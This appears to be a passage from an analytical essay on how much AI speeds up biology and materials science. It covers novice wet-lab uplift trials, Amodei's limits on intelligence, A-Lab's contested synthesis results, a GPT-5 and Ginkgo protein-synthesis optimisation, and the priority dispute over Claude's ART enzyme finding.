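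Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks in one statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that LLMs would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% probability that LLMs help at all. This is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would give, because the researchers chose the model after the trial and it assumes that the effects on different tasks are related. It is still the best single summary of the trial, and it suggests a modest benefit.

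Results for partial progress were similar. The researchers split the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the share of participants who reached each step was higher in the LLM group at every step except the final completion of assembly.

That exception explains much of the headline result. Participants could attempt production only after succeeding at upkeep, so those who succeeded at production had completed two of the three core tasks. Fourteen people with LLMs did so, compared with nine in the web group. Only four of those 14 also completed assembly, while five of the nine did. These numbers are tiny, but the LLM group's lead disappeared at assembly, so it is important to know what went wrong there.

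### Hands, questions or answers

The beginners with LLMs might have failed because they lacked the manual skill, did not know what to ask, or got wrong answers from the models. The benefit of better models depends on which explanation is right. Better models will give better answers, and may learn to draw out what a confused user needs, but users will still have to practise the lab work themselves.

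Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single LLM. This fits the idea that the beginners lacked physical skill, since video, unlike text, can show how an experienced person holds and moves things. In Collins's terms, the videos supplied ostensive knowledge, much as Checkhov did when he showed the Glasgow group how to hang a crystal. Yet LLMs seemed to help most with upkeep, which relies heavily on technique, and not at all with assembly, where much of the difficulty lies in making the right choices on paper. If a lack of physical skill were the whole explanation, the pattern should have been reversed.

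There is some evidence that people used the models badly. Forty per cent of the LLM group never uploaded a picture, although the models could interpret photographs, and total use ranged from almost none to a great deal. But neither people who used the models more nor those who uploaded more pictures succeeded significantly more often at upkeep. This is weak evidence against poor use as the explanation, because people who are stuck probably ask more questions.

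The transcripts most clearly support wrong answers as an explanation, at least for assembly. Participants easily got step-by-step instructions for upkeep, but for assembly they needed the models to analyse data and recommend particular parts, and the models often got these wrong. The LLM group made its first request for supplies sooner than the web group, but the two groups requested the correct supplies at similar rates.

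AISI had found a related weakness in tests without beginners. Models could find the pieces for a design of this kind in online databases but struggled to complete the whole design, for instance by putting pieces in the wrong order. So computer tests of that skill, instead of general knowledge, could reveal part of the failure.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the transcripts in November 2026. They found that the 2025 models often gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also report that 2026 models gave more accurate advice, including in cases where an older model had recommended the wrong parts and method.

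Wrong answers and poor questions are hard to separate completely. An expert may notice that a bad recommendation makes no sense, while a beginner follows it and orders the parts. Hong and colleagues suggest that tests written by experts therefore overstate how useful a model is to beginners. Between the second week and the last, participants in the LLM group came to think that the models had helped them less, while those in the web group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

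If wrong answers were the main problem with assembly, repeating the trial with newer models should show a larger benefit there. It might show little change in production, where a larger share of the LLM group succeeded but more than 80% of people still failed.

### Why the real difficulty could be higher or lower

The trial was easier in some ways than working alone would be. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, simplified some tasks, and let people work on the tasks separately instead of carrying the product of one into the next. Completing each task this way does not show that someone could set up a laboratory and do them all in order.

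Other features made the task harder. Participants could not study at home, ask a friend or pay for a course, and they had to stop after eight weeks. About 45% of the web group had not succeeded at upkeep by then, and the trial cannot show whether more time would have helped. It shows that 156 hours was enough for about one person in 17 to learn the whole sequence, but not how long a beginner takes to learn it.

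Participants also had only four hours of training with LLMs. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, thinks trials like this may underestimate what the models can do, because users are slow to learn how to get the best from them and other companies take months to build tools around a new model. Unlike a written test, the trial measures the model and the person together, and both are improving.

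### Smaller and unpublished studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study at the Los Alamos laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted the same three-day task. Five could use the web and OpenAI's o1 model, and five could use only the web. Three of the five with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three.

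If the model made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The researchers say the study was too small to be conclusive. Experts also stepped in to help people who were stuck, which probably raised both groups' results.

While preparing the study, the team tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound, and it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The model was guessing about a particular machine, much as the AI manager of the Stockholm café ordered eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The volunteers could see the mistake at once, unlike the beginners who ordered the wrong parts. Using o1 seemed to solve this, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

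AISI has also run laboratory studies with beginners. It says that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM", and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding differs from Active Site's, but the 2025 report does not give the number of participants, their success rates, or the results of any group without LLMs, so it is hard to know whether AISI found a larger benefit or set an easier task.

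### The dispute in late 2026

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published in October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio challenged the idea that inexperience is a reliable protection against misuse. Mak had also worked on the analysis of the trial's transcripts. The three and their co-writers, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, say that people use "tacit knowledge" for any know-how that an experiment requires. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals risk relying on inexperience too much.

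Active Site's trial partly supports Vogel, who sat on its advisory board, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. The handling exercise and the upkeep task are basic skills, and most beginners with web access learned them within weeks. Assembly and production may also be basic to a professional, but more than 80% of participants failed at each. The tacit-knowledge argument is therefore too crude if it treats laboratory skill as a single barrier, and so is any argument that assumes beginners will find a skill easy because experts do. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley were also writing about whole programmes, which involve far more than five separate tasks, and no trial has tested that part of their case.

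Test designers have begun to write questions that look more like work at the bench. In November 2026, OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, described in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. Its 100 routine tasks use raw experimental data, because older tests rely on charts and images chosen for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of failed experiments and conflicting observations. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but still falls short in places. The test should give better warning of wrong answers, but it does not involve beginners or physical work.

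No one appears to have published a trial like Active Site's with 2026 models. Righetti wants a new trial every six months. He says the main obstacle is finding people who can run one, more than the cost, which was $1.9 million for the first. Setting up the first trial took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models while the beginners were working in the lab.

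## AI systems that run experiments

A beginner can learn from a video how to keep a laboratory sample healthy, but even a well-read chemist has to try making a predicted compound to find out whether it can exist. Since 2023, several groups have connected AI systems to robotic laboratories that run such trials in large batches. Their results give some idea of how much an AI system can reduce the time spent waiting for experiments.

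### How much does being smarter help?

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) forecasts how fast AI could advance biology. Amodei imagines an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He uses the economic idea of marginal returns to estimate what it could do. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot. Similarly, the marginal return to intelligence is low in a laboratory that is waiting for its cells to grow.

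He lists five things that may hold back even a very intelligent system:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells, animals and hardware take time, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
- Data may be missing, as they are in particle physics.
- Some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow so fast that a much better computer extends the forecast only slightly.
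- Laws, safety rules and habits restrict what people may do and how quickly they adopt something new.
- Physical laws, such as the limit on the speed of light, are absolute.

Amodei thinks intelligence can get around some of these limits over time, for example by inventing a test in cells that replaces one in animals. He guesses that AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years.

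Amodei argues that more than half of the progress in biology comes from major discoveries made about once a year, usually tools such as CRISPR gene editing or genome sequencing. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck, and many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Amodei thinks more and better researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. He doubts that they could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because experiments and equipment need an "irreducible" number of attempts.

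Suppose a project now spends half its time on trials and half on thought. By the learning-time formula, making thought a hundred times faster makes the whole project ten times faster only if the trials also take about a fifth as long as they do now. Amodei expects AI to choose better experiments and run many at once. He also points out that many discoveries don't depend on each other, so biologists could make ten times as many a year without speeding up any single one tenfold.

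The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Part of the 25 years was spent waiting for data. In 2005, biologists searched databases that had barely existed in the 1980s and found that some of the DNA in these bacterial sequences matched viruses. Amodei also counts only discoveries that worked, not the ideas that looked just as promising but failed when tested. A smarter researcher might have to test many of those too.

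Some people think real-world data and institutions limit progress so much that better intelligence would add very little. Amodei names the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised this concern, though he doubts that either fully holds the view. A related argument is that most skills take practice, and AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise on.

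Other readers found Amodei too cautious. In the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter saw no argument for why AI would stop at the level of the best humans. Another asked why Amodei expected powerful new tools only in biology, since nanotechnology or humanoid robots could speed up the experiments themselves. This point holds for experiments delayed mostly by manual work, but not for those limited by how fast cells grow or respond.

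### Protein structures that took decades to collect

Amodei cites AlphaFold as proof that AI can solve problems in biology that people could not. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 measured protein structures, which researchers had been adding to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. They typically measured each one by growing a crystal of the protein and scattering X-rays off it, which could take months or years. At a common estimate of about $100,000 per structure, measuring them all again would cost about $17 billion.

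AlphaFold then extended the benefits of this investment to many more proteins. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) reports that the AlphaFold database now holds predictions for more than 200 million.

Few fields have a store of measurements like the Protein Data Bank, where every entry records a structure in the same format, as a list of the positions of atoms. The protein's sequence, which prediction programs take as input, is cheap to read and easy to record. Journals began requiring scientists to deposit their structures, and since 1994 a regular contest has tested prediction programs on unpublished structures. Elsewhere in biology, Amodei says, data are plentiful but rarely isolate one effect from "the other 10,000 confounding things that are going on".

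Chemists who make new solid materials have published many thousands of recipes, but they rarely publish the ones that failed, so a program that learns from journals has mostly successes to learn from. A new laboratory therefore has to find out for itself what does not work.

### Seventeen days at A-Lab

Robots have run cycles of experiments since the 2000s, when King's machine Adam tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes. A-Lab, a laboratory in Berkeley, applied the idea to inorganic powders, trying to make 58 compounds that calculations predicted to be stable (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*).

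For each compound, a program trained on 33,343 published recipes proposed up to five combinations of ingredients, by analogy with similar materials. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces, held them at full temperature for four hours, ground the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. If the compound made up half of the product or less, another program used the reactions observed so far to choose a new recipe.

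Over 17 days, A-Lab tried 355 recipes and reported making 41 of the 58 target compounds. Only 37% of the recipes worked, but recipes based on the published literature produced 35 of the 41 compounds. The program that learned from failures improved the results for nine targets, including six that earlier recipes had failed to produce at all. It also recorded which pairs of ingredients react and what they form, so it could skip recipes whose outcome it could already predict. This cut the number of possible experiments by up to 80%.

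Szymanski and colleagues chose the final target compounds by checking which ingredients they could easily get. People also loaded the powders and cleaned the sample holders. After the robots failed to make 17 of the targets, the researchers reground some of the products by hand and heated them to a higher temperature, which produced two more compounds. Solid-state chemists know this technique, but nobody had built it into the robots' routine.

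Berkeley Lab says its A-Lab can process 50 to 100 times as many samples a day as a person. A-Lab averaged 21 recipes a day during its 17-day run, which would mean a person finishes one sample every two and a half to five days. That seems slow, since a chemist can also put several crucibles in a furnace at once.

### Were the materials new?

Critics accepted that A-Lab's robots worked but disputed what they had made. A powder scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. A-Lab's software calculated the pattern the predicted compound should give and estimated how much of the measured pattern this accounted for.

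Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 claimed compounds, including the two made with human help, and concluded that none was new. They thought two-thirds were probably known materials. In the predicted crystals, each metal has its own set of positions, but real crystals are often disordered, with two metals sharing positions at random. The two arrangements can give very similar X-ray patterns, and the database that supplied the targets contained no disordered materials. They also criticized the original researchers for looking for evidence of the target without properly checking whether known compounds explained the pattern equally well.

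Gerbrand Ceder, who helped lead the project, conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality [XRD] refinement on these samples", according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. XRD refinement means adjusting a model crystal until its X-ray diffraction pattern fits the measured one. Ceder maintained that the project aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues withdrew the broad claim of novelty, saying they had meant only that the materials were new to the prediction platform. They re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They also removed one more compound because the training data had included it by mistake. Helix (2026), a Northwestern University magazine, dates the correction to January 2026 and gives an error rate of 12%, which seems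 to count the removed compound as well as the four inconclusive ones.

The correction leaves A-Lab with 36 confirmed compounds out of 57 targets, or 63%. That is a good result for 17 days of work, and it contradicts Leeman and colleagues' view that the software had misidentified most of the products. But it supports their view that automated analysis was not reliable enough. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) reports that the four inconclusive compounds were, on average, structurally much further from known materials than the confirmed ones. Four is a small sample, but the difference hints at where the analysis went wrong. An automated laboratory is likely to be least reliable on unfamiliar materials, which are the ones it is meant to find.

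The robots finished in 17 days, and the correction came more than two years after the article. That gap overstates how long checking takes, because journals are slow and nobody worked on the dispute full-time. Still, when a laboratory produces results faster than specialists can check them, the delay shifts to the checking.

A newer version of A-Lab uses language models to reason about air-sensitive materials. According to *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), its robots carry out the synthesis on their own, but the measurements are only partly automated.

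### GPT-5 mixes proteins

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave OpenAI's language model GPT-5 a task with a clearer measure of success. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had the model look for mixtures that make one fluorescent protein more cheaply without living cells. This method, called cell-free protein synthesis, mixes DNA with the extracted contents of broken-up bacteria and several dozen chemicals.

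GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells. Most wells held test mixtures, with four copies of each mixture. Software rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. Robots at Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston then filled the wells, left them for about 20 hours and measured how brightly they glowed. GPT-5 received the results and designed the next round.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What people changed |
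|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Gave GPT-5 no examples, and adjusted chemicals that the robots dispensed poorly |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Returned the first results to GPT-5 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding chemicals that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Improved the DNA and cell extract, and gave GPT-5 the internet, a computer, more data and a new paper on the subject |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Little |
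| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Ranked GPT-5's designs by how thoroughly it had reasoned |

The rounds add up to 28,008 mixtures, but Smith and colleagues report a total of 29,527, and 36,000 for the whole project. After six months, the cost per gram of protein had fallen from $698, the best published figure, to $422, and the yield had risen by 27%.

Before it had seen the new paper, GPT-5 used its existing knowledge to suggest several of the cheap ingredients that made the paper's recipe work. Only two of its 480 plates had serious design flaws. In one, a unit conversion error meant that every well contained just two sugars.

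It is harder to work out how much of the saving came from GPT-5. The cost per gram is

cost per gram = cost per litre / grams per litre

The cost per litre fell 23%, from $1,676 to about $1,283, so cheaper mixtures and higher yields contributed roughly equally. DNA and cell extract made up more than 90% of the old cost. Judging by the reported prices, about five-sixths of the saving per litre came from using less of those two ingredients, and the laboratory's standard procedure fixed the amount of both. GPT-5 found mixtures that still made plenty of protein with less of them, but people had also improved the DNA and extract. The largest jump came in round 3, when people changed almost everything else as well.

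People also prepared the chemicals, loaded and unloaded the machines and wrote all the robots' procedures. They made the final comparison by hand in small tubes, where the reactions get more oxygen. The cheapest mixture made about ten times as much protein in a tube as in a plate, so the rapid trials in plates were an imperfect guide to the reported result. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the team tested one protein in one system, and that the work "still involves practical details that need experienced operators". When Smith and colleagues tried one of the mixtures on 12 other proteins, they could detect nine of them.

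### What the formula shows about the two laboratories

Both laboratories saved most of their time by running many trials at once.

| | A-Lab | GPT-5 and Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|
| Trials (n) | 355 recipes | About 29,500 mixtures |
| Trials at a time (k) | About 21 a day | 1,656 to 7,809 a round |
| Shortest time for a trial (τ) | 4 hours at full temperature, plus heating and cooling | Usually 20 hours |
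| Time taken | 17 days | Six months |
| Time if run one by one | About a year, at one a day | 67 years |
| Gain | 36 confirmed compounds | 40% lower cost per gram |

The Ginkgo work needed only six rounds in sequence, each with a 20-hour reaction, which adds up to five days. The other 97% of the six months went on things such as preparing chemicals, waiting for machines, ordering supplies and improving the procedure. The first three rounds took about 40 days each, and the last three about 20. People who expect robots to speed up experiments are right about this kind of delay. A better-organised laboratory could probably do the same six rounds in a few weeks without any improvement in GPT-5.

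Choosing better trials can also help. Anthropic had Claude design proteins that stick to a chosen target, and two companies made and tested the designs. According to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*, between 23% and 35% worked, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical project. Raising the success rate from 12.5% to 35% cuts the average number of tests needed to find a working design from eight to about three. This saves money but little time, because laboratories test such designs side by side. The figures come from Anthropic, whose *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that the share of working designs ranged from 90% on one target to zero on another, so a higher average doesn't help someone who needs a protein for the target on which every design failed.

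Researchers can also shorten a trial by learning to predict its result early. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review from November, describes work by Attia and colleagues on fast charging. Wearing out a battery takes months, but their software predicted a battery's life from its first charging cycles. It screened 224 ways of charging in 16 days, a job the team estimated would otherwise have taken more than 500. The team then confirmed the best ones with full tests.

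### An enzyme system with two discoverers

Existing data can contain facts that nobody has noticed. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual enzyme system, which the company named ART, in viruses that infect bacteria. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, about 950 AI agents searched more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. After 21 hours, one agent spotted a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for one of the enzymes, somewhat like the repeats in CRISPR.

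The search amounts to about 20,000 hours of work by a single agent, or more than two years without a break. Anthropic says an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for this type of analysis. Running many copies at once removed the delay here because the sequences were already in public databases and the agents did not have to wait for one another.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had studied the same system for four years but had not yet published its findings. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he and his colleagues had used Claude for the past three years and shared key findings with it. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the New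 York Times report, adds that he had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models.

Anthropic denies this, saying that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists cannot see those conversations, and that it knew of no published work describing the system. It acknowledges that other researchers had already identified the enzyme, and claims only to have recognised the pattern beside it. Mestre says his group had also found the pattern more than a year earlier.

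There is no public evidence that Mestre's work reached the model. Two groups that search the same data can easily find the same thing, and Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's prompt asked broadly for "interesting new examples" of the enzyme. But the company's report did not include the exact prompts, so outsiders cannot check how much guidance the agents had. This matters for judging how well Claude can explore an unfamiliar field, because it would have needed far less searching if it had learned, even indirectly, that something interesting lay near these enzymes. Similarly, physicists who knew that a laser could work persisted until theirs did.

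The dispute also shows a new way unpublished knowledge can spread. Scientists used to share early findings in conversation with colleagues, but many now type them into a chatbot owned by a company in the same field. Mestre has said he will switch to other companies' models.

Neither the 21 hours nor the four years produced a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's researchers have not worked out what ART does. Finding out will take experiments on real molecules and cells, which adding more agents to the database search will not replace.

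### Waiting that cannot be shared out

Some delays remain however many laboratories a company owns. A population of cells that starts at N₀ and doubles every d hours reaches N cells after

d × log₂(N/N₀) hours

A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes can produce a billion descendants in about ten hours, while a human cell that divides once a day needs about a month. Starting with a thousand human cells would save ten days, but a researcher who has edited one cell and wants a pure population has to start with that cell. Growing many such populations in parallel doesn't make any of them ready sooner.

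Clinical trials yield more than this, though only partly. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work. To detect an average improvement δ among patients whose results vary by σ, a trial typically needs about

16 × (σ/δ)²

patients in each group. A drug that shifts the average by a tenth of σ needs 1,600 patients in each group, while one that shifts it by half of σ needs only 64. If AI systems found much better drugs, hospitals could recruit enough patients much sooner. Covid vaccines worked so well, and infections were so common, that regulators approved them in about nine months. Amodei thinks two would have been enough.

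A trial can also finish sooner by enrolling more patients if it is counting events that could happen on any day. Suppose a trial needs 200 heart attacks to give a clear answer, and 2% of its patients have one each year. It can follow 5,000 people for two years or 10,000 for one. But enrolling more patients cannot reveal harm that appears only after years of use.

An early warning sign can shorten this wait, as it did for the batteries, but researchers first have to know they can trust it. In the late 1980s, doctors in an American trial gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known sign of danger. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but more patients died on them than on a placebo. Reasoning about heartbeats had not settled whether the drugs would save lives, and the doctors learned the answer by counting deaths.

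Ageing has the same problem over a much longer period. Amodei thinks a reliable biological marker of human ageing may be what the field needs most, because researchers could then test a treatment in months. They can look for candidate markers in stored blood from people who have since died, which gives them decades of follow-up at once. But those people did not take the drug being tested, so their samples cannot show whether a drug that improves the marker also lengthens life. Amodei accepts that scientists might double the human lifespan within five to ten years of powerful AI arriving without yet knowing it.
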